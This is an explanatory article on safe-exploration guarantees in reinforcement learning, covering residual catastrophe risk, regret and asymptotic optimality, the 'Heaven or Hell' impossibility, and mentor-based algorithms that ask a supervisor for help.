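# What Level of Residual Catastrophe Risk Should Safe-Exploration Guarantees Aim For?

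## What is a safe-exploration guarantee, and what risk does it leave?

A safe-exploration guarantee is a theorem that bounds the harm a learning agent does while it is still learning, under stated assumptions. The agent, which may be a controller that steers a robot or a program that recommends treatments, makes a series of decisions and adjusts its behaviour based on the results. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, gives them a numerical reward after each decision and trains them to maximize the total. An agent explores when it tries an action whose effects it does not know. A bad result usually does little harm and teaches the agent something, but sometimes it kills a person, which no later success can make up for.

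Unless the agent knows every danger in advance, no such theorem removes the risk altogether. The residual risk is the probability of catastrophe that remains after all safety measures, including the guarantee, are in place. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemicals put numbers on the residual risk they will tolerate. Learning theorists have mostly proved that the risk shrinks, or have left the permitted level as a blank for the user to fill in. (In alignment research "exploration guarantee" also has another meaning, as in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025): evidence that a model in training is not passing over strategies that would earn it high reward.)

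### Why a learner has to try things

A doctor sees how a patient responds to the treatment she chose, but not how the same patient would have responded to the other one. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) builds its account on the fact that a learner finds out what an option does only by choosing it. The learner must therefore use some decisions to explore rather than exploit what it already knows. In the multi-armed bandit problem, the simplest model of this situation, a player repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average payouts. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) presents the result that the player's total shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays.

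A game-playing program can safely learn by making mistakes. It loses thousands of games, but someone resets the board, and the losses use only electricity. A surgical robot that learned the same way would kill patients. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, reserve the word "catastrophe" for such irreparable errors. The term is deliberately broad. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, apply it to a serious medical error, a crashed vehicle and bioterrorism. A catastrophe is therefore harm that nobody can repair or make up for later, at any scale from a fatal crash to human extinction, so a risk figure means little unless the reader knows which scale it refers to.

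Most of the theory assumes the difficulty away. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) complain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that much of the field considers only environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. Other work resets the agent at regular intervals or caps the loss from a single decision. Optimism under uncertainty, the strategy of treating an untried option as promising until it proves otherwise, makes sense under any of these assumptions but can be ruinous without them. Liaw and Plaut prove that if losses are unbounded and the agent may meet situations arbitrarily far from anything familiar, an agent that always acts on its first turn, whatever it sees, can have an infinite expected loss.

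*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that arises without the assumptions, which it calls "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but nothing indicates which is which, so no algorithm can do better than guess. Every safe-exploration guarantee therefore has to rely on some information that the agent did not get by trial and error, and the guarantee is only as good as that information. The information may be a region that the designers know to be safe, a harmless fallback action, or a mentor, which is a supervisor whom the agent can ask what to do and whose own performance sets the standard for the agent's.

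### Hazard, horizon and regret

For example, a delivery robot might travel on pavements and make 1,000 decisions a day, such as whether to cross, when to wait and which side of a pushchair to pass. A catastrophe here means a fatal collision with a pedestrian. At decision t, the robot faces a situation, or state, s(t), and takes an action, a(t). Its policy, π, is the rule that turns states into actions, so a(t) = π(s(t)), and this rule changes while the robot is learning. The horizon, T, is the number of decisions that a guarantee covers, which is 365,000 for a year's work.

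The hazard, h(t), is the probability of catastrophe at decision t, given that none has happened yet. The robot's chance of getting through all T decisions without a catastrophe is the product

A(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

Plaut and colleagues use the same product, with 1 − h(t) as the agent's "payoff" at each step. Each hazard is conditional on no catastrophe having happened yet, so the chain rule of probability allows the multiplication even if the decisions are not independent. The risk over the whole horizon is 1 − A(T). It never exceeds the sum of the hazards, and it is close to that sum when the sum is small. Even a constant hazard of one in a million adds up to 0.365 over a year, which gives a 31% chance of a fatal collision.

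Nobody can measure h(t) directly. The robot's owners learn whether it hit someone, and perhaps that it nearly did, but not how probable a collision was. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that their agent never observes its payoffs.

Regret measures the gap between the agent's performance and that of a reference policy over a horizon of T decisions. In most of learning theory, performance is the sum of the rewards, and the usual aim is sublinear regret, which means that the average regret per decision, R(T)/T, goes to zero as T grows. The total may still grow without limit. If the robot's regret is the square root of T, it reaches about 604 after a year and 1,910 after ten, while the average falls from 1.7 per thousand decisions to 0.5. This is a respectable result if each unit of regret is a late parcel, but if each unit is a pedestrian's death, the robot has killed about 1,910 more people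 in ten years than the reference policy would have.

Plaut and colleagues therefore compare products instead of sums when the concern is catastrophe. Let M(T) be the chance that the mentor's choices, in the situations the agent actually met, would have avoided catastrophe throughout. Regret is R(T) = M(T) − A(T), and the aim is subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as the horizon grows. A learner that could discover dangerous actions only by taking them could not achieve this (in the bandit problem, even the best learner's total regret keeps rising). It becomes possible when the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without taking it, which a mentor's answers allow.

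Rearranging the definition gives

1 − A(T) = (1 − M(T)) + R(T).

The agent's risk is the mentor's risk plus the regret. If the mentor's choices carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal collision over the year, an agent with no regret carries the same risk. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and say that high-stakes applications ought to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such person exists, it may be better to do without the application.

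### Three promises that sound alike

A theorem may guarantee that the hazard vanishes over time, that the total risk vanishes as the horizon grows, or that the total risk stays below a fixed level over a stated horizon. People tend to summarize all three as "provably safe", although they mean quite different things for the delivery robot.

A vanishing-hazard guarantee means that h(t) goes to zero as t increases. If the robot's hazard is one in a million in its first year and halves every year after that, the guarantee holds, but the chance of a fatal collision at some point is 52%, with most of that risk in the first year. If the hazard instead starts at one in a billion and halves in the same way, the chance falls to about one in 1,400. Both robots satisfy the guarantee, so a buyer cannot use it to tell them apart. Sublinear regret, when the regret sums the probability of catastrophe, is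 a related guarantee under which only the average excess hazard goes to zero.

Asymptotic optimality is a related but still weaker property. An agent has it if its prospects eventually match those of the best possible policy. The comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up, which for a delivery robot could be the bottom of a canal. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent in a trap therefore counts as optimal, because the best policy would do no better from there.

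In Plaut and colleagues' guarantee, total risk approaches zero as the planned horizon T grows. Within any single deployment, accumulated risk still only goes up. The designer chooses the algorithm's settings from T before the robot starts. Suppose, for illustration, that these settings hold total risk to one divided by the square root of T, spread evenly over the decisions. A robot built for one year then has a total risk of one in 604 and a hazard of about one in 220 million per decision. One built for ten years has a total risk of one in 1,910 and a hazard of about one in 7 billion, some 32 times lower from the start.

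This is a much stronger guarantee than a vanishing hazard, but on its own it still sets no numerical limit on the risk. A bound of 1,000 divided by the square root of T also goes to zero, yet it exceeds 1 for any deployment shorter than 2.7 years and so rules nothing out over that period. The risk a bound allows depends on its rate and constants. Where the theorem concerns regret, only the excess over the mentor's risk vanishes.

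The fixed bound states that 1 − A(T) is at most δ. This number, the failure probability, is the chance, fixed in advance, that the guarantee does not hold. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) provides an example. The agent is a rover on unfamiliar Martian terrain, where a single mistake may do lasting damage, so Murali and colleagues consider guarantees that hold only after learning ends, or only on average, insufficient. The algorithm estimates from noisy measurements how safe each place is and puts a margin of error around the estimate. It lets the rover enter a new place only if the pessimistic end of the margin is still safe and the rover can get back. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe state. The proof needs a safe starting area, well-behaved measurement noise, known effects for each move,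 and a known limit on how steeply safety can change from one place to the next.

The user picks δ. At 5%, a common choice in statistics, the theorem can hold even if one delivery robot in twenty kills someone. In theory, a far smaller δ requires only moderately more measurements, because δ enters the margin of error only through the square root of a logarithm. On a map of 10,000 places, cutting δ from 5% to one in a million widens the part of the margin that comes from noise by about a third. Offsetting this takes fewer than twice as many measurements.

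Doubling the data appears to make the system 50,000 times safer only because δ leaves out the possibility that the assumptions are false. If the engineers are 99% sure of their limit on how steeply safety changes, they can't use the theorem to justify a residual risk below about 1%, whatever δ they choose.

The risk that a guarantee leaves also depends on the constraint δ applies to. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with probability 1 − δ, its agent satisfies its safety constraint in every episode. The constraint is that an episode's expected cost stays within a budget. Suppose each delivery is an episode, a fatal collision has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.01. The robot could then have a roughly 1% chance of killing someone on every trip and still satisfy the constraint. Collisions late in an episode could be even more likely, because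 the method discounts later costs. This definition of safety is sensible for budgets of money or battery charge, but for deaths the budget is itself a risk level that someone has to justify.

Regulators generally state risk in a fourth form, as a probability per year or per unit of activity, such as an hour of flight. A fixed bound is the easiest to convert. If T is 365,000 decisions, a year's worth for one robot, then δ is already a yearly limit for that robot, provided that the assumptions hold and that "unsafe" means what the regulator means by it. Converting a guarantee about total risk in the limit requires its constants and an estimate of the mentor's own risk. Converting a guarantee about vanishing hazard requires the hazard at every decision, starting with the first. Unless theorists can supply these missing quantities, no one can hold a learning agent with either of these two guarantees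 to the kind of limit that already applies to airliners.

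## Why can a risk that falls to zero at each step still end in catastrophe?

Suppose the delivery robot's hazard at decision t is 1/(t + 1). It starts at one half, falls to about one in 1,000 by the end of the first day and to about one in 365,000 by the end of the first year, and goes to zero in the limit. The chance of avoiding catastrophe through T decisions is then

A(T) = 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

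because each denominator cancels against the next numerator. Only one robot in 1,001 gets through its first day without killing someone, and a robot that runs forever is certain to kill someone eventually.

If the hazard is instead 1/(t + 1)², the product becomes (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which tends to one half. Half of these robots therefore never have a fatal collision.

The two cases differ in the sum of the hazards. The series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never passes 0.645. The chance of getting through a step with hazard h is 1 − h, which is at most e^(−h). The chance of never having a catastrophe is therefore at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the hazards, and it is zero if the sum is unlimited. If the sum is finite and no single hazard equals 1, the hazards beyond some point add up to less than 1, so the robot keeps a positive chance of never causing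 a catastrophe.

A finite total hazard can still be intolerable. With the squared hazard, half of the robots kill someone, nearly all of them on the first day. If the hazard is instead one millionth of 1/(t + 1), the total is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain, but the risk stays low for a very long time. It is about one in 81,000 over the first year and reaches 50% only after a number of decisions that has some 300,000 digits.

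One remedy is to state the requirement for a whole stretch of time at once. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for monitoring deployed AI systems, requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risks from a system's data, hardware and model all stay within budget at every one of the next T steps. δ therefore already covers the risk that accumulates within that window. But if the operator renews the guarantee after every window, δ itself can act as a constant hazard, and at 1% per window the chance of a breach passes one half after 69 windows.

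### Heaven or Hell

A designer would like to make the total risk tiny from the start, but, as the "Heaven or Hell" problem showed, trial and error alone cannot do it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis that credits the example to Marcus Hutter's 2005 work, describes two possible worlds. In the first, action α brings a reward of 0 forever and action β brings a reward of 1 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. An agent that chooses α has a regret of m after m steps in the first world and zero in the second, and choosing β reverses these results.

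Choosing at random does not help. If the agent picks α with probability p, its expected regret is pm in one world and (1 − p)m in the other, and one of these is at least m/2. The average regret per step therefore never falls, because the agent learns only after making the one decision that matters. Theorists call a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret on it, so the class of general environments is not learnable.

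The thesis also identifies an assumption, recoverability, that makes sublinear regret possible again. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy for t − 1 steps and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their prospects from step t onward goes to zero as t grows. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) relies on the same assumption for its regret bound, but catastrophes violate it by definition.

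### Judging the agent from where it stands

In the Heaven or Hell problem, regret compares the agent with the reference policy from the first step. The reference policy goes to Heaven, so an agent that makes a single fatal error and ends up in Hell falls behind by 1 at every step, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. Sublinear regret measured this way would protect against such errors, but no agent can guarantee it without further assumptions.

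Many proven regret bounds use a milder comparison. Plaut and colleagues explain that standard online learning scores the agent and the reference policy on the same sequence of situations, the ones the agent actually met. Suppose the robot kills a pedestrian on its tenth decision and makes no other mistake. If the largest possible loss on one decision is 1, its total regret stays at 1. Its average regret after a year is 1/365,000 and still falling, as sublinear regret requires.

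The sublinear bound disappears when researchers count all the winnings lost to ruin. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) changes the bandit problem so that play ends for good once the player's net losses reach a preset limit, B. Its examples are a drug trial, where an ethics committee might set the limit, and an investor with a starting budget. If every round wins or loses 1, then B straight losses at the start end the game, whichever options the player chose. With B = 5 and no option that wins more than 60% of the time, this happens in at least 1% of games, whether the horizon T is a hundred rounds or a billion. A player who knows the best option also runs some of this risk, but a learner adds to it with every early round on a worse option, and early ruin forfeits winnings in proportion to T.

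Riou and colleagues proved that no policy achieves sublinear regret in this game. They split the regret into the ordinary regret of a player who survives and the probability of ruin, and derived a lower bound on that probability. They then settled for a policy that no other policy beats in one version of the game without doing worse in another.

Asymptotic optimality is even more lenient. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of it. Let V*(t) be the most future reward any policy could expect after the first t steps, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V(t) be what the agent's own policy will earn from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(t) − V(t) goes to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time goes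 to zero, so it can still make infinitely many bad mistakes as long as their frequency falls to zero.

Both values are calculated from the agent's own history, so once the agent is in Hell, both are zero and the gap between them closes. Lattimore and Hutter thought this was unavoidable when an agent must learn in an environment where some mistakes are permanent. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that even an agent that destroys itself on the first step meets the strong definition.

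### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

According to the 2016 thesis, even a careful asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any trap might contain hidden treasure. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, repeats the warning that in uncertain environments with traps they must explore boldly enough to fall in eventually. Cohen and colleagues later turned the argument into a general theorem.

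The agents must handle every environment that a computer program could generate, including random ones. The theorem makes one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven: no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1, which would mean permanently receiving nearly maximal reward. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as this doesn't fill the whole period it cares about.

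The central step is a lemma called "Try Everything". If a recognizable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will try every plan that a program could carry out, such as accelerating through a crowd, infinitely often from that situation. Suppose instead that the agent tries a plan n times, always with bad results, and never tries it again. Consider a second world that matches the real one exactly until attempt n + 1, which brings maximal reward forever. This world is absurd, but a program could generate it, so the agent must eventually act optimally there too. Because the agent never makes that attempt, its experience and behaviour are the same in both worlds. In the second world a value of 1 is always within reach, but the agent's own value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, which contradicts the agent's asymptotic optimality.

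No amount of bad experience rules out the second world, since n can be any number. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous, but he thought flying unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump.

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some plan would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. By the lemma, the agent keeps carrying out that plan. After n separate attempts, the chance that the event has still not happened is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero. If ε is one in a million, this bound is about 37% after a million attempts and one in 22,000 after ten million. This proves the theorem that, with probability 1, every event either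 happens or becomes inaccessible. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, for which the event either happens or stops being accessible in a fixed share of all steps.

Catastrophe can happen even though the hazard at each step falls to zero. Inq, the agent constructed in the 2019 paper, explores less and less as it has less left to learn. But if it never stops exploring, its probabilities of exploring at each step must have an infinite sum, as the hazard 1/(t + 1) does.

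Applied to the event "the agent gets destroyed", the theorem implies that either the agent is destroyed or its own destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated in the second case. The word would be odd for a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot can't lose every opportunity for self-destruction without losing most other abilities too. Cohen and colleagues point out that psychiatric hospitals believe even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

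The theorem applies equally to a fatal collision with a pedestrian. Such a collision may be inaccessible because engineers have confined the robot to an empty warehouse or limited it to a harmless speed. That may be welcome, but the safety then comes from the engineers' restrictions rather than the agent's learning rule. An inaccessible collision can also still happen, because "inaccessible" means only that there is no recognizable situation in which its probability is repeatedly above some fixed ε.

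If Heaven is accessible, an agent could in principle avoid this result by finding Heaven and then no longer exploring, although Cohen and colleagues note that the three most interesting asymptotically optimal agents they review keep trying everything even then. The theorem also covers only agents that can exclude no computable environment in advance, so a designer could avoid the result by giving the agent enough prior knowledge to exclude some environments, including the one in which the next charge through a crowd leads to paradise.

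The remaining way to avoid this risk is to give up asymptotic optimality. AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward according to its prior beliefs, does so without any special safety rule. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 after that. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the date never comes. At the first step, testing the second action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first, so the test is worthwhile. After a failed test at step 100, the agent puts the probability of "never" at 102/103, and another test has an expected value of at most about 0.455. The agent therefore stops testing, and if the date does come, it will miss the higher reward forever.

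Whether that caution protects anyone depends on the prior. The 2016 thesis constructs "dogmatic" priors under which AIXI does not explore, or follows almost any policy its designer chooses as long as the rewards do not get too close to zero. An agent that stops exploring because its prior exaggerates the dangers is safe only if the policy it keeps following happens to be safe.

### Low regret with an unlimited peak

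Control engineers face a related problem when they have to steady a machine whose dynamics they do not know. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, solved a very small version of it exactly. A single number, x, measures how far the machine has strayed from its target. At each step the machine multiplies x by an unknown constant a, which lies between −Δ and Δ. The controller adds a correction, u, and an outside disturbance, w, of size at most 1 comes on top:

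x(t + 1) = a × x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Safety here means keeping the peak low, where the peak is the largest deviation x reaches under the worst possible constant and disturbances. Ho proved that the lowest peak any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ. The minimax-optimal controller achieves this without ever experimenting. It tracks the range of values of a that fit the data so far and corrects as if a were at the midpoint.

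Ho then added probes to this controller, for instance at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each larger than the last. Regret counts the steps on which x goes noticeably beyond 1, which a controller given the value of a would never allow. Each probe adds at most three such steps, so regret grows only as the logarithm of T. A million steps contain 19 probes and so add at most 57 to regret, apart from a fixed number near the start. With probes at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, a million steps contain only four probes and regret grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of T, but the probes and the peak still grow without limit.

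The minimax-optimal controller, by contrast, can do very badly when measured by regret. Let Δ be 9 and a be 1, with a single disturbance of 0.1 at the start and none afterwards. The midpoint of the possible range is zero, so the controller makes no correction and x stays at 0.1. This deviation is too small to provide the information needed to narrow the range, so the controller never learns. If the loss at each step is the size of x, regret grows by 0.1 per step and reaches almost 100,000 after a million steps, even though x stays far below the guaranteed maximum of 10.

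Ho shows that the contrast between these two examples does not come from their different measures of cost. When the cost is the size of x in both cases, a suitable schedule of growing probes still has an unlimited peak even though its regret is of order √T. Ranking controllers by regret would then put the dangerous one above the one with the best possible safety guarantee.

The result concerns a one-dimensional machine with free, unlimited corrections and disturbances that an adversary chooses. Ho cites problems with accumulated costs in which the optimal controller explores, and does not claim that exploration is always harmful. No engineer would install ever larger probes, but the regret bound holds for a controller that has them, so a regret bound alone cannot show that a controller is safe.

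### What limit results are good for

Theorists prove results about the limit partly because they can prove little else in general environments. The 2016 thesis reviews the alternatives. Every policy satisfies Pareto optimality. Bayes optimality depends so heavily on the prior that it can justify almost any behavior, and sublinear regret cannot be guaranteed because of the Heaven or Hell problem. Only asymptotic optimality is attainable, demanding and independent of the prior. The thesis acknowledges that an agent's behavior over any finite number of steps has no bearing on whether it is asymptotically optimal. Finite guarantees would be better, it says, but they are impossible without additional assumptions.

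Limit results also show which assumptions matter. The thesis proves that an agent whose expected gap from the optimum goes to zero also has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable and the discounting is suitable. A designer who wants to rely on this bound therefore knows to check whether the robot can recover from its mistakes on a real pavement.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic program is even weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. Given any such program, one can build an environment that runs a copy of it, gives a reward of 0 for the action the program would choose, and gives 1 for any other action. The program then never receives a reward, although a reward of 1 is always available. They also showed that no deterministic agent, computable or not, meets this standard under some forms of discounting that make an agent look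 further ahead as it ages. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, but it chooses at random when to explore and looks only a bounded distance ahead.

A proof that success in the limit is impossible also rules out any guarantee that the gap shrinks to zero at a stated rate, because such a guarantee would imply success in the limit. Cohen and colleagues' theorem predicting eventual catastrophe is less decisive, because it gives no date and the destruction may come long after any real machine has stopped running.

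This result is useful in practice because it helps designers rule out unsuitable goals. Cohen and colleagues argue that the usual goals of reinforcement learning are unsuitable for dangerous environments, and that even experimental work on safe exploration lacks direction unless researchers know which formal guarantees are available. Their agent, Mentee, aims only to do at least as well as a mentor, who explores for it.

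## What does asking a mentor for help guarantee?

Mentee leaves all its exploring to the mentor. At each step it estimates how much its beliefs about the world and the mentor's policy would change if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of handing over therefore goes to zero, and that Mentee's prospects eventually become at least as good as the mentor's. In their experiment, the agent moved around a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than this mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed over control on about 7% of steps.

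Both theorems describe behavior in the limit, and they compare Mentee with the mentor starting from whatever situation Mentee has reached. Cohen and colleagues promise only that Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own, it may still generalize badly from what it has seen and destroy itself. Bounding the total risk requires some assumption about how far the mentor's answers apply to situations in which Mentee didn't ask for help.

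### Borrowing the mentor's answers

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the delivery robot observes its state s at each decision and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor. If it asks, it sees and takes the action m(s) that the mentor's fixed policy prescribes. The payoff μ(s, a) is one minus the hazard of taking action a in state s, and the product of the payoffs is A(T), as before.

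The robot never observes payoffs, so they cannot affect what it does. A single run of the algorithm therefore satisfies the bounds for every payoff function that fits the assumptions. Nobody has to tell the robot whether a fall into the canal counts as a catastrophe, as long as the mentor avoids such falls and the assumptions hold for them too.

The main assumption is local generalization:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖.

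Here s is the robot's current state, s′ is any other state, and L is a constant. Each state is a list of n numbers, and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two lists. The left side compares the effects of taking two actions in s, the one the mentor would take in s and the one the mentor would take in s′. Suppose the only number that matters is the distance to the nearest car, and L is 0.001 per metre. If the mentor crossed when the car was 41 metres away, the robot can cross at 40 metres with a hazard at most one in a thousand above the mentor's.

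### Why occasional questions are not enough

A robot that asked at every decision would match the mentor exactly, but the mentor would then be making every decision. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the number of questions to be sublinear in T, the number of decisions, so that the share of decisions on which the robot asks goes to zero. They proved that local generalization alone does not make this safe. For any algorithm that asks this rarely, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1 as T grows. A regret of 1 means that the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe and the agent certainly causes one.

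The proof divides a street into f equal sections. In each section, a coin flip in effect decides whether the safe action is to keep left or keep right. Both actions are perfectly safe at the boundaries between sections. The wrong action becomes more dangerous towards the middle of a section, at the steepest rate local generalization allows, up to a hazard of L/(2f). The mentor knows the safe side everywhere, but an answer in one section doesn't help the robot in the next, so a robot with far fewer answers than sections has to guess in most of them.

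If the robot's position is random, it is wrong about half the time, and a wrong choice has an average hazard of L/(4f). Its hazards over T decisions therefore add up to about LT/(8f). If f, the number of sections, equals T, this sum stays near L/8 however long the robot runs. The proof instead uses an f that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T. If the robot asks √T questions, for example, f can be T^(3/4), and the sum grows as T^(1/4). Knowing L and its entire route in advance would not help the robot.

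In this construction, the complexity of the mentor's policy increases without limit as the horizon lengthens. Few human supervisors follow a separate arbitrary rule for every situation. For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues restrict the mentor to a class of policies that an ordinary learner could learn if no mistake were fatal.

### Few errors, each of them cheap

The robot makes an error when its action differs from the one the mentor would have taken. Hedge, a standard online-learning algorithm, keeps the number of errors low. It gives a weight to every candidate policy (or, if there are infinitely many, to a finite set that approximates them) and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. At each decision, the robot has a small fixed probability of asking the mentor. When it asks, it reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the mentor.

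A familiarity check limits how much risk each error adds. Before taking the action recommended by the policy that Hedge picked, the robot looks for earlier states where it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, and where the mentor took that same action. If the nearest such state is more than r away, the robot asks again. Otherwise it acts, and by local generalization its hazard exceeds the mentor's by at most L × r.

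The designers set r to T^(−2/(2n+1)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the robot then makes about T^(1/(2n+1)) errors, and each adds at most L × T^(−2/(2n+1)) to the risk, for a total of at most L × T^(−1/(2n+1)). The robot makes more errors over a longer horizon, but the risk each one adds falls faster than their number rises, so the total goes to zero.

The robot needs the familiarity check because a single error could be fatal without it. It also needs Hedge, because otherwise it might err at every decision, and r would have to shrink faster than 1/T to compensate. With r that small, covering even a one-dimensional street would take about as many questions as there are decisions.

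The full theorem states that the expected regret is of order

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

and the expected number of questions is of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + D^n).

"Of order" means up to a constant factor, which the theorem does not specify. D is the greatest distance between any two states the robot meets. The symbols d and σ describe how hard the mentor's policy is to learn.

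In one version of the theorem, d is the VC dimension of the policy class, which is the size of the largest set of states on which the class's policies can produce every possible pattern of two actions. For example, the class "cross if the nearest car is more than c metres away", with one policy for each c, has a VC dimension of 1. At any single distance, some policies cross and others wait, but no policy crosses at 20 metres and waits at 30. An adversary who chooses the states can make a learner fail even with this simple class, by always picking a new distance between those the learner already knows about. The theorem therefore also requires the states to be σ-smooth, which means that no set of states is ever more than 1/σ times as probable as it would be under a uniform distribution.

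The other version lets an adversary choose every state, and its bounds don't depend on σ. Here d is the Littlestone dimension, which measures how many errors the adversary can force on a learner who knows the class. This dimension is infinite for the crossing rules. Both versions cover two actions, and Plaut and colleagues extend them to more by learning the answer to a separate yes-or-no question for each action.

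Plaut and colleagues conclude that avoiding catastrophe with a mentor's help is no harder than ordinary online learning without catastrophes. This holds for which policy classes an agent can learn, but not for how fast its regret falls. Regret falls roughly as one over the cube root of T if one number describes the state, and as one over the 21st root if ten numbers do. Their later paper on irreversible dynamics shows that other learning algorithms can replace Hedge. Its bounds have exponents of (2n+1)/(2n+2) for questions and −1/(2n+2) for regret, so the robot asks less often but its regret falls slightly more slowly.

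### As safe as the mentor

A bound on the regret, M(T) − A(T), limits only the risk the robot adds to the mentor's own. M(T) depends on the states the robot actually met, so a mentor who would never have entered a busy junction must still know how to get the robot out of one.

If the mentor's hazard never falls below some fixed positive level, M(T) goes to zero as T grows. The regret does too, however badly the robot behaves, because both the mentor and the robot are certain to fail eventually. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is trivial in this case. Their conference slides and later paper instead define regret as log M(T) − log A(T). If this difference is small, the ratio of the robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe to the mentor's is close to one, even when both chances are tiny. The bound on this difference requires every payoff to stay above some positive minimum,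 and it gets weaker as that minimum falls.

A safe mentor is easier to find than a perfect one, because a safe mentor only has to avoid dangers, not recognize them all. Cohen and colleagues argue that in complex environments a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar, while being unable to recognize them as dangerous. A supervisor who only vetoes the agent's proposals would fail to block those sequences. Plaut and colleagues add that many high-stakes applications already have a suitable person present, such as a doctor who oversees a surgical system or a backup driver in an autonomous car.

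The theorem also assumes that this person always follows the same policy and answers every question before the robot has to act. A backup driver whom the car consults once a month may be slower and less attentive than one who drives every day. The bounds don't account for this, even though the algorithm is designed to make questions rare.

### Reward as well as safety

So far, the robot's only aim has been to avoid catastrophe at least as well as the mentor would from the same states. In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues consider a robot that also has parcels to deliver. Its actions now determine which states it meets next, and some moves are irreversible. Regret becomes the mentor's expected total reward minus the robot's when each follows its own path from the same starting state, so it now includes the reward the robot loses by falling into Hell early.

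They proved that the same algorithm has an expected regret of order

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

in the σ-smooth version, with a number of questions that has the same exponent. Both are sublinear. Earlier theorems of this kind for irreversible environments covered only finitely many states, whereas a robot on a real street hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice.

The proof splits the lost reward into the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the robot reaches and the loss from reaching worse states. The loss from worse actions is at most the regret in the catastrophe problem. To bound the loss from worse states, the proof takes any set of states and treats the chance of moving into it as the payoff. Because the robot never observes payoffs, the guarantee about catastrophes applies to all such sets at once. At any step, the robot's chance of being in a given set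 therefore falls short of the mentor's by at most the catastrophe regret. Over T steps, the loss from worse states is at most T times that regret, and adding the loss from worse actions brings the total to at most T + 1 times.

Because of this factor of T, the result about reward is weaker than the one about catastrophe. The robot's total extra risk of catastrophe goes to zero, but its lost reward goes to zero only as an average per step. Low reward regret does rule out a high probability of early ruin. If the robot loses half a unit of reward per step in Hell, then falling in at the start with probability q loses it about qT/2 in expectation. But a robot that kills a pedestrian and carries on delivering may lose at most one unit of reward, so only the separate bound on catastrophe covers that case.

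The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the robot will do better than its mentor. The algorithm learns only from the mentor's answers, not from rewards, whereas Mentee uses its own rewards and can outperform a mediocre mentor.

For this result, local generalization has to apply to the robot's next state. If the robot borrows the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of where it ends up must change only slightly. This can be a severe requirement when every move has an exactly predictable result, because an action that puts the robot one centimetre to the left then has no outcome in common with one that puts it one centimetre to the right. The mentor's actions for any two states closer than 1/L would then have to lead to exactly the same place. Some randomness in the robot's movements makes the condition easier to meet, because the possible outcomes overlap.

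### Similarity and the policy class

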